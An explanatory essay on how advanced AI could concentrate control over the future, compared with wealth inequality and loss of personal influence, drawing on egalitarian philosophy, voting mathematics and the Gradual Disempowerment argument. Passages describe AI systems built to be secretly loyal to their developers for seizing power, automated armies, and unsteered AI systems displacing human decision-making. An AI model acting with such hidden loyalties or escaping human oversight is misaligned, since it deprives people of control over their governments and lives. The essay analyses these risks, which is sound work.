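# Concentrated control, inequality and the loss of personal influence over the long-run future

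## Wealth, influence and control: what is being compared

Concentrated control over the long-run future is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which one person or a small group decides the largest questions, such as who governs and what AI systems aim at, without needing anyone else's consent. It is often discussed alongside two other outcomes, a very unequal distribution of wealth and a loss of influence by most or all people. Writers tend to treat the three as one, partly because one can lead to another. But they don't always occur together. For example, a society with billionaires can still have working elections, and a dictator can rule a society where incomes are equal.

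### Why advanced AI raises the question

Power today depends on the cooperation of many people. An employer needs workers, a ruler needs soldiers who will carry out orders, and an elected government needs votes. Because these people can refuse, they have some influence over those above them, even in countries where the constitution gives them none.

Labour is the most general case. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a valuable good that nobody can seize, since a state can lock a worker up but cannot confiscate the ability to work. Large projects have needed many willing workers. According to her 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems could do all of that work, someone with enough computing power could run a project of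 the same size without persuading anyone to work on it. About $50 trillion a year, around half of world GDP, is now spent on human labour. If that share fell a lot, most income would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and people who own little would find it increasingly hard to catch up through hard work.

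Even a dictator depends on a coalition of supporters, including soldiers, to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a police force and army of drones and robots, built to follow orders with total loyalty, would end that dependence. The person giving the orders need not be a head of state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the leaders of AI projects could seize power by building systems that are secretly loyal to them. An automated army would remove the choices of ordinary soldiers, which have mattered even in very small coups. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, but a coup on that scale works only if the rest of the armed forces stand aside.

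AI could make votes matter less without replacing them. Elected governments have a legal reason to look after their citizens and also an economic one, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue, the economic reason would disappear. Hadshar sketches what might follow in a country like the United States. Elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

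All of this depends on AI becoming able to do most or all economically valuable work, and on access to the best systems staying narrow. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving at its present level, she would expect only moderate concentration, of a kind that history has already seen, and that if everyone gained equally from AI, there would be little to worry about. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

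### The present spread of power

80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which "a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future". Seizing the government of a single country, even a very powerful one, would not qualify, because no single institution makes all of the important decisions today. 80,000 Hours also restricts the term to power held by humans, but acknowledges that there is no clear line between people concentrating power and AI systems doing so.

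The present world is unequal. By the article's figures, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, comes to about 0.6%. Even this figure overstates Walmart's share, because it compares total sales with GDP, which counts only the value that each business adds.

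More recent data broadly confirm the political figures and show how quickly they can change. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It puts 74% of the world's population in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and only 7% in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also constrain the executive. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop, so the total depends heavily on how researchers classify one country.

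Wealth is even more unequally distributed. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half of humanity, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. The Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity* reports from the same study that the richest tenth own 75% of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%. But the people in the top 0.001% have different businesses, nationalities and politics, and are far from being a single decision-maker.

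### The main terms

Inequality here means differences between people in what they have, such as income, wealth or length of life. Income is what a person receives over a year, and wealth is what the person owns at a given moment, so a retired landowner may have a great deal of wealth but a modest income.

Personal influence is how much one person's choices and values affect what happens, here mainly in the long-run future. People exert it when they vote, strike, invent something or change a neighbour's mind. People can have equal influence and still have very little, as voters do in an electorate of a hundred million.

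Control over the future is a stronger notion. It is the ability to settle large, lasting questions about who governs, what AI systems aim at, and how people use the resources available to them. Control is concentrated when one person or a small group can settle those questions without anyone else's consent. A ruler who follows public opinion on every issue but could stop tomorrow still holds concentrated control. Under continued inequality, by contrast, many people and institutions share control very unequally, and none can decide alone.

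Disempowerment is the loss of influence by most or all people, whether to other people or to systems that no person directs. When this happens slowly and nobody seizes power, researchers call it gradual disempowerment. Concentrated control therefore disempowers everyone outside the ruling group, but people can also lose influence without anyone else gaining it. A dominant actor is a person, group, state or company that no rival or coalition can stop. A dominant state could be democratic at home, in which case no small group would have sole control, although foreigners would have little say.

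### Four test worlds

Four imagined worlds make these distinctions easier to keep in mind. They are deliberately simplified, and nobody forecasts any of them in exactly this form.

World 1 is a continuation of today's world. Wealth is very unequal, some countries hold meaningful elections, states and companies compete, and no single person or group decides alone.

In World 2, a thousand people own nearly everything, but they may or may not also decide everything. They might quarrel among themselves or live under laws that other people write. Whether ownership on this scale would bring control is a question of fact that the definition should leave open.

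In World 3, one ruler decides everything and pays everyone, including themselves, the same high income. 80,000 Hours considers a similar outcome possible, in which most people have no political power but might live better than the very richest do today, if those in power chose to permit it. On the podcast, Hadshar thought an enlightened welfare state of this sort would still be a lot less good than a future with proper representation and deliberation.

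In World 4, incomes are equal, and automated systems that no person steers make the decisions. This could have happened without a machine takeover, if people delegated one task after another until nobody could overrule the systems. World 4 falls outside the 80,000 Hours definition because no human holds power there, but its inhabitants have as little say as the subjects in World 3.

### Measuring unequal shares

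Economists usually summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient. Pick two people at random, find the gap between what they have, and average that gap over all possible pairs. Dividing by twice the average holding gives the coefficient:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $x_i$ is what person $i$ has, and $\mu$ is the average. The result is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything. The Insider, citing UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*, gives wealth Ginis of 0.82 for Russia and 0.77 for the United States at the end of 2025. The global split given above (2% for the poorest half, 75% for the richest tenth and 23% for everyone in between) implies a wealth Gini of at least 0.76. The true value must be higher, because this calculation ignores differences within each group.

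When wealth is already extremely concentrated, the Gini coefficient is a poor measure of further concentration. If $k$ out of $n$ people own everything in equal shares and the rest own nothing, the Gini is $1 - k/n$. With 8 billion people, a thousand equal owners give a Gini of 0.999999875, and a sole owner gives 0.999999999875. Going from a thousand owners to one might transform a society's politics, but it changes the coefficient in the seventh decimal place. The change is small because the Gini covers the whole population, and almost everyone owns nothing in both cases.

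The effective number of holders separates the two cases at once. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of owners is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. If a thousand owners each hold a share of 0.001, the squares add up to 0.001 and the effective number is 1,000. For a sole owner it is 1. Unequal shares lower the number sharply. If one person holds half of everything and five hundred others hold 0.1% each, there are 501 owners, but the effective number is only about 4. Competition economists call the sum of squares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to judge how concentrated a market is. The formula also gives a rough measure of concentration among countries today. If no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, the effective number of countries, weighted by income, is at least four.

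The measure needs more care when applied to control than to wealth. Nobody publishes accounts of who holds what share of control, so the shares have to be estimated. The measure also leaves out the rules for making decisions. If one member of a council has 51% of the votes and forty-nine others have 1% each, the effective number is about 3.8. That suggests several members share control, but under majority rule the largest member wins every vote. The effective number is also too high when owners act together, since a thousand owners who always do so are in practice one holder. It is a useful first description, but it doesn't show who can block whom, so that has to be examined separately.

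| World | Who decides | Gini coefficient | Effective number of holders of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Today continued | Many, in unequal shares | Wealth: at least 0.76 | Unknown, but well above 1 |
| 2. A thousand owners | Left open | Wealth: almost exactly 1 | 1,000, if control follows equal ownership |
| 3. One ruler, equal incomes | The ruler | Income: 0 | 1 |
| 4. Equal incomes, unsteered systems | No person | Income: 0 | No value: no person holds a share |

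Someone with only income statistics could not tell World 3 from World 4, or either from a rich democracy with equal pay. Judged by income alone, both worlds are perfect, and far better than World 1, where hundreds of millions are very poor but no one can decide for everybody. Whether Worlds 3 and 4 really are better depends on what people lose in each of these worlds and which loss is worse.

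## Inequality: what is wrong with it, and whether it matters when everyone is rich

Philosophers disagree about why it is bad for some people to have much less than others, and some think it isn't bad in itself. The disagreement makes little practical difference today. A transfer from a billionaire to someone living on $3 a day narrows the gap between them, helps a person who is badly off and brings them closer to having enough, so almost everyone who cares about poverty or equality can support it. In a world where the poorest live better than today's richest, these reasons would no longer all support the same transfers.

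### Four accounts of what is wrong

Larry Temkin's *Inequality* (1993) defends the view that it is bad, because it is unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Derek Parfit's lecture "Equality or Priority?" (1991) uses the name telic egalitarians for people who, like Temkin, think equality makes an outcome better. Parfit imagined a world divided into two halves, where the people in each half don't know the other exists. Everyone in one half has a well-being level of 200, and everyone in the other has 100. A telic egalitarian thinks this inequality is bad, although nobody caused it or is aware of it, and might even prefer a world with everyone at 140, where the average is lower.

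How serious the inequality is depends on whom the worse-off compare themselves with. Temkin considers the average person, the best-off person, and everyone who is better off. Suppose 999 people are at level 100 and one is at 1,100. The average is 101, so each of the 999 is only 1 below the average but 1,000 below the best-off person. A few vast fortunes in a rich world could give everyone else a trivial complaint or an enormous one, depending on the comparison. Raising everybody by the same amount would not change either complaint, because the gaps would stay the same. Most telic egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can still think a rich, unequal world much better overall than ours.

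Parfit suspected that many people who object to inequality are really moved by a different thought, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He called this the priority view. It concerns how badly off people are in absolute terms. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, he observed, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian ranks outcomes by a sum of this kind:

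$$W = \sum_i f(u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the well-being of person $i$, and $f$ rises more slowly as well-being increases, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If the poorest lived better than today's richest, helping them further would be less urgent than helping anyone alive now. But a prioritarian would still rather give the next unit to them than to someone even better off.

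Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. In his example of how equal shares can be disastrous, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares of four would kill all ten, while unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt set the threshold for having enough well above survival. On his account, a person has enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, without having more. Most people living better than today's billionaires would presumably meet that standard, so his view gives the least reason to object to inequality in a world where everyone is rich.

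Elizabeth Anderson thought that egalitarian philosophers had become too preoccupied with compensating people for bad luck. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) she pointed out that egalitarian political movements had instead fought hierarchies in which some people could command, exploit or look down on others. On her account, people have a claim to whatever they need to escape oppression and take part in society as equals. Beyond that she accepts unequal incomes, though how much inequality she accepts depends on how easily the rich can turn money into status and political influence. She would therefore still object to a world in which trillionaires could buy elections, even if its poorest people lived comfortably.

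### The levelling-down objection

Parfit's best-known argument against telic egalitarianism starts from the fact that there are two ways to close a gap.

1. Suppose inequality is bad in itself. Then removing it makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
2. One way to remove it is to make the better-off worse off and help nobody. In a world where some people are blind, for example, someone could blind all the others without giving their eyes to anyone.
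3. This change is worse for some people and better for no one.
4. A change that is better for no one cannot be better in any respect.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The argument applies equally when everyone is rich. If one person owned a thousand galaxies and another owned one, a telic egalitarian would have to accept that destroying 999 of the first person's galaxies would make things better in one respect.

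Some egalitarians accept this. They reply that equality is one value among several, and that nobody should level down because the loss of sight or of galaxies far outweighs the gain in fairness. Their position is consistent, but critics find it hard to believe that blinding people improves anything even slightly.

Temkin instead rejects step 4. He asks whether it would be bad for the worst murderers to live better lives than saints. Many people think it would, even if no individual would be better off under a different arrangement. Parfit's earlier work on future people contains another counterexample. Suppose one generation uses up most of the world's resources, and its choice also changes who is born later. The people born into the poorer world are no worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. Most of us still think saving the resources would have been better, although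 it would have been better for none of those people. If that is right, step 4 is false as a general rule, but someone could accept both examples and still reject equality as a value.

In "Egalitarianism and the Levelling Down Objection" (2001), Andrew Mason replies more cautiously that equality has value only when it benefits at least some people. This avoids the objection but leaves unclear why the fairness of a distribution should depend on whether anyone gains from it.

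Other critics of inequality don't face this problem. Prioritarians see no benefit in levelling down because it helps no one. Parfit's deontic egalitarians object to inequality when it results from injustice, so they don't have to regard destroying wealth as an improvement. They wouldn't object to his divided world, which nobody arranged, but they might well object to a law that gave some people a thousand galaxies and others one. Anderson can say that levelling down sometimes helps people. If a fortune lets its owner control a town, destroying the fortune frees the other residents even if they receive none of the money.

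### Diminishing returns to wealth

Much of the case for redistribution rests on the fact that money is worth less to people the more of it they have. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being:

$$u(w) = \log_2 w$$

If each doubling of money adds one unit of utility, someone with $10 million is about 10 units better off than someone with $10,000, because they are about ten doublings ahead. If everyone became 200 times richer, the two would have $2 billion and $2 million. The poorer person would be 7.6 units better off than before, but the gap between them would still be about 10 units.

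A fixed transfer, however, does less good as people grow richer. Giving $10,000 to someone who has $10,000 doubles their wealth and adds one unit of utility. Giving the same sum to someone with $2 million adds about 0.007 units, roughly 139 times less. Redistribution can still do as much good as before if the transfer grows in proportion to wealth. The person with $2 billion could double the poorer person's $2 million by giving up 0.1% of their fortune, the same percentage as before growth. The poorer person's gain in utility and the richer person's loss would also be the same as before.

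The result depends heavily on the curve. The next table compares four curves for two people, one of whom always has a thousand times as much as the other.

| How utility depends on wealth | What happens to the gap in utility when everyone becomes 200 times richer |
|---|---|
| Proportional to wealth | Grows 200-fold |
| Square root of wealth | Grows about 14-fold |
| Logarithm of wealth | Stays the same |
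| Minus one divided by wealth | Shrinks to 1/200 |

The claim that relative poverty will stop mattering once everyone is rich therefore holds only if the returns to wealth diminish faster than logarithmically, or if there is a threshold like Frankfurt's. That is plausible for houses and food. But returns can also rise sometimes, as Frankfurt noted against economists who relied on the smooth curve. Someone with $999 can't buy a medicine that costs $1,000, so one more dollar can benefit them more than the dollar before it did.

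The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. For comparison, about 2% of income in the United States now passes through charity and 25% through government. He expects at least the required amount to be redistributed, although he accepts that people in the first industries to be automated could have a very bad time before the growth arrives. His arithmetic is right, but his benchmark is today's standard of living. The estimate may reassure someone who accepts a fixed threshold at that level, but it gives no reassurance to a telic egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself.

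### The dispute over "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a rich and unequal future in much more detail. The project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the scenario, subtitled *Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Meanwhile, people become very rich. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. According to a footnote in the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold over the 2030s.

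The dispute is about what happens afterwards, which the project describes in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. (Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.) People receive claims on resources in space. One commenter on the Alignment Forum announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, put each person's share at about a ten-billionth of everything humans can ever reach. If humans can reach 20 billion galaxies, each person gets two.

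Owners can trade their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, and some people buy up other people's claims. This lets those who were rich before superintelligence turn their wealth into permanent property in space. The plan reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also raises the possibility of a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic, and of handing out resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

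A court on Earth could not enforce ownership of a galaxy millions of light-years away. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the proposal. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage in its star system, check how the inhabitants use their computers, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. There would also be rules against slavery and torture, although the supplement acknowledges that even a superintelligence might need some time to decide exactly where to draw the line.

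#### Luxuries or years of life

The epilogue treats the outcome as tolerable because even the poorest people are rich by present standards. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Its author would be grateful for the scenario as a whole, placing it between the 95th and 99th percentile of likely outcomes, but refuses to accept a permanent underclass.

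The main argument is that owning more galaxies could let a person live longer. All life and computation gradually use up negentropy, the capacity to do useful work, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. People soon tire of extra mansions, but they might not tire of being alive, and the years available to them would grow almost in proportion to the resources they own. On this view, a person with one galaxy has been "sentenced to die roughly 1000x sooner" than a person with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. The author adds that people in rich countries still die of poverty, from rationed medication, homelessness and untreated illness, although famine and plague no longer kill many of them.

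The argument has two steps, and both are open to doubt. The first is that more resources mean proportionally more years of life. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The energy from fusing all the hydrogen in 100 billion suns, if stored without loss, would power one brain for around $10^{47}$ years. Nobody knows whether ordinary matter lasts that long, so the owner of a single galaxy might reach some other limit well before running out of energy, and 999 more galaxies would then add nothing to their lifespan. Benefits are more likely to grow in proportion to resources for owners who want to think much faster, enlarge their minds or create other people. The same is true of the total number of happy lives, which a utilitarian would count.

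The second step is the assumption that each further year is worth as much as the last. Many people would agree for the years between 80 and 100, but nobody has the experience to judge this for a life of a billion years. If extra years become less valuable, the gap between the two owners is smaller than a thousandfold, though it doesn't disappear. If they keep their value, the first row of the table applies, and the gap between rich and poor grows in proportion to the resources people divide.

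Alexander reached the opposite conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything, and that people would be fine even if they did. He argues that because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Frankfurt could agree if the moon's owner could reasonably be content with it, which is less certain if a moon supports a far shorter life than a galaxy does. A prioritarian would want the next million years of life to go to the moon's owner. Anderson would ask what happens to people who offend the giver, since the moon is a gift.

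Distance might weaken some of these complaints. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, Alexander suggests that the rich might settle together on one world and everyone else on others, so that the average person in the year 10,000 would never have met anyone with a different level of wealth. This closely resembles Parfit's divided world. If the rich left everyone else alone, Anderson would have much less to object to, but Temkin would see no improvement.

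#### Would people sell?

The epilogue's inequality comes largely from the sale of claims, so it matters whether people would sell. The commenter who valued the shares doubted they would. They argued that giving everyone a share of the universe would flood the market, and that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. A rough calculation supports the point about money. The world's assets are now worth about $500 trillion. If they grew 200-fold and buyers spent all of that on half of the 20 billion galaxies, each would sell for $10 million. Someone who sold two galaxies would receive $20 million, about twelve and a half years of the dividend at its 2035 level.

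Buyers would not spend everything they had, so the price would be lower. It is less clear whether that would deter sellers. People who understand what they own would have a reason to keep it if the price were low, but people who don't care about distant galaxies might take whatever they are offered. The LessWrong author expects people to accept low offers, and cites the cheap sale of privatization vouchers in Russia in the 1990s.

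#### Shares that nobody can sell

The post makes two proposals, which it describes as the product of a few minutes' thought. The first is to make the shares inalienable. Everyone would receive an allotment that they could not sell, borrow against or lease for a thousand years. The law already restricts some sales of this kind. Americans cannot sign over their Social Security benefits or most of their pension rights, many countries ban the sale of organs, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery.

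A ban would prevent some exchanges that benefit both sides, an objection the author anticipates. For example, someone who wants a comfortable life on Earth and has no use for a galaxy could not sell it to someone who would fill it with happy people. The author replies that we already forbid people to sell their own futures, and that nearly everyone would find some use for a galaxy, if only by mining it and sending the proceeds home. The first reply is stronger if galaxies determine how long people live. If they are mostly surplus, the comparison with selling oneself into slavery fails, and the ban looks more like a rule against selling inherited land.

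Enforcement might be easier than it sounds. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could enforce contracts between distant star systems when both parties ask. If they declined to enforce sales of protected shares, buyers would have no assurance of keeping them. Catching disguised transfers would require much closer surveillance, but Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to police only a short list of very serious harms.

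#### Allocation in stages

The second proposal is to leave most resources unallocated. Governments could divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, in line with existing wealth if politics required it, and assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years later through a competition or civic process. The first stage would allocate only around ten million stars, well under 0.01% of the 400 billion in our galaxy. Waiting to allocate the rest would also sacrifice less than it might seem, since nobody can reach a star 2,000 light-years away in less than 2,000 years.

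The division of the Americas is a historical argument for going slowly. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, according to *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a treaty dividing the Americas between them. They had no maps, and people still disagreed about whether Columbus had found a new continent. If a mistake affected only one stage, later generations could correct it in the next.

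One commenter objected that people would defeat the process by copying themselves. If each round gave every person an equal share, someone with 999 loyal copies would collect a thousand shares. The author would treat all copies of a person as one claimant, and would prohibit people from forcing their children to adopt their aims, because that violates basic rights. But copies who have lived apart for centuries would be different people in most respects, and each would receive a thousandth of what everyone else gets, through no fault of their own. The author also concedes that people who used their first allotment to make themselves more capable would have an advantage in later competitions, which the rules would need to correct for.

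Neither proposal takes away anything that people already own. The author chose them partly for this reason, agreeing with the project that large-scale redistribution is politically out of reach. Another commenter was less sure that it is, arguing that today's defences of inequality, that it rewards hard work and helps markets function, would not apply once AI did the work. The commenter added that many people oppose redistribution because they hope to become rich, and that they would have to give up that hope.

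The whole argument assumes that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to think that company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. The LessWrong author sets this objection aside and asks only what people should aim for if the scenario's assumptions hold. That is reasonable for a moral argument, but neither side has shown that anyone will face the choice.

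### Equal holdings under one ruler

World 3 has a single ruler, but incomes are high and equal, so a telic egalitarian who looks only at holdings would not object to it. A prioritarian would find nobody badly off, and by Frankfurt's standard everyone probably has enough. The remedies in the "AI 2040" dispute would not remove the ruler's power. The ruler could still decide who may leave the planet, even after giving every person an inalienable galaxy, holding a new allocation every century and living only as long as everyone else.

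Alexander's essay on capitalism contains a milder version. He imagines each of today's billionaires as the immortal "god-king" of a colony world, competing for subjects by offering better living conditions, and he counts this among the outcomes that seem benign. It may be benign in terms of living standards, and the subjects can at least move to another king's world, unlike people in World 3, who have nowhere else to go.

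Someone who cares about the distribution of well-being could reply that having a say in one's own future is part of living well, so the subjects of World 3 are worse off than they look. This may be true, but if a high enough income can make up for the loss, the reply can't explain what is wrong with World 3 once its subjects are paid enough. Anderson's account avoids this problem, because the subjects do not stand as equals to their ruler however much they are paid. The ruler could stop the payments at any time, which puts the subjects in a position that political philosophers call domination.

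## Personal influence: how it is lost and why it matters

The subjects of World 3 are rich and equal, but they have no say in any large decision. How much they have lost depends on what "influence" means. People use the word for several quantities, and one can be high while another is zero.

### Three measures of influence

A person's share of control is the fraction of all decision-making power that they hold, such as one vote in a million. Their decisiveness is the chance that the result would have been different if they had chosen differently. Their success is the chance that the result is the one they wanted, whether or not they helped cause it. Researchers who study voting rules use the last two terms, and all three are easiest to measure in elections.

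Suppose $N$ people vote between two options, and each is equally likely to choose either. A single voter decides the result only if everyone else splits evenly. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) calculates how often this happens, following an argument by Lionel Penrose.

1. Let $N$ be odd and write it as $2j+1$, so that there are $2j$ other voters.
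2. Those voters can fill in their ballots in $2^{2j}$ ways, all equally likely.
3. In $(2j)!/(j!)^2$ of those ways, exactly $j$ people choose each option.
4. Dividing the number of even splits by the total number of ways gives the chance that our voter decides. Stirling's formula, which approximates the factorials of large numbers, then simplifies the result:

$$D = \frac{(2j)!}{(j!)^2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{2j} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

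With three voters the exact answer is 1/2, and the approximation gives 0.46. With a million voters it gives about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250, which is 800 times the voter's one-millionth share of the vote. The voters' chances can add up to more than one because everyone on the winning side is decisive at once when an election is decided by a single vote. Each voter's chance also shrinks more slowly than the electorate grows. With 100 million voters, a hundred times as many, it is only ten times smaller.

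A voter's chance of being decisive depends heavily on the assumption that voters toss fair coins. If each voter independently chose the first option with probability 51%, the chance of an even split among a million people would be about $10^{-90}$, even though everyone would still have one vote. But nobody knows the true level of support before an election. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, studies a model in which every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In this model, each voter's decisiveness is exactly $1/N$, the same as their share.

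In the coin-toss election, a voter always wins when decisive and wins half the time otherwise, so their success is $1/2 + D/2$. With a million voters, that is 50.04%, compared with 50% for someone without a vote. In Kirsch's model, success is about 75% however large the electorate, because when most people lean one way, any given person probably leans that way too and so ends up on the winning side. Someone with the same leanings as everyone else but no vote would also get their way about 75% of the time, and in an electorate of a million, having a vote would raise that chance by only one in two million.

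| Person | Share of votes | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a million coin-toss voters | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 50.04% |
| Someone without a vote in that election | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| One of a million voters in Kirsch's model | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 75% |
| Someone without a vote but with the same leanings | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| A council member with 1% of the votes, where another has 51% | 1% | 0 | 50%, if their views are unrelated |
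| A sole ruler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A person can therefore have no influence and still live in a world they like very much. In a close election, by contrast, every voter might have an unusually good chance of deciding the result, but nearly half of them will still lose.

### Losing influence while incomes stay equal

Income statistics would miss most of the ways in which people could lose influence. If a ruler cancelled elections but left everyone's pay alone, the Gini coefficient would not change. It also would not change if one generation wrote a constitution that nobody could ever amend, though everyone born later would be equally unable to alter it.

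Inequality can fall even as people lose influence. Suppose AI systems take over all work, and the government replaces wages with an equal payment to every citizen. Incomes become more equal, and most people may be better off. But they can no longer strike, and they depend on a payment that somebody else could stop.

Gradual delegation, which could produce World 4, might also happen on a small scale. A town council might let software set its budget because the software does it better, then let it choose contractors and write the planning rules. Each step could be sensible, and the councillors would still have equal votes, but they might no longer understand the software well enough to overrule it.

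### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how nearly everyone could lose influence even if nobody sets out to seize power. It uses "alignment" to mean how far a system does what people want, and applies the term to economies and governments as well as AI models. Its argument has six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states now do roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
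2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others.
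6. If all of them drift far enough, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. If elections and consumer choice were enough to keep institutions working for people, the end of human labour would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues believe that institutions' dependence on people has mattered more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

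#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. So people do much of the producing and most of the buying. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and serve it, and the customer has money because somebody else wants the customer's work.

Companies would have several reasons to break this link. A firm that waits for human managers to approve each decision could lose out to one that doesn't. A human expert takes years to train, while copying an AI system requires only the computing power to run the copy. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws for people, but few such rules cover software. If young people expect a profession to disappear, fewer of them will train for it, which makes automating it more urgent.

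In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well from investments or government payments while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. Eventually most economic activity might serve purposes that mean nothing to anyone. This could happen even if incomes were perfectly equal. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

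#### Culture

Ideas, customs and beliefs also compete, and so far they have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of a culture's material, and increasingly consumed it too, a belief could spread however much it harmed people.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. Sydney is also weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because it spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

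A better comparison may be their example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors, and their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but those cultures have little influence on the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

#### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper cites rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens without that need. Their governments can pay off the army and the elite without taxing the public, and citizens take less part in politics. The paper also gives the opposite examples of South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments needed educated workers. Both became democracies within two generations.

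These cases support the claim that dependence matters, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Existing institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from workers. Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, though, so full automation would be a much harder test.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes a legal form, the A-corp, through which AI systems could accumulate resources, and responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* grants that voting might continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until the people they represent could no longer follow what was happening. Each voter would have the same share of the vote and the same chance of deciding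 the election as before, but the result would have less effect on how people were governed.

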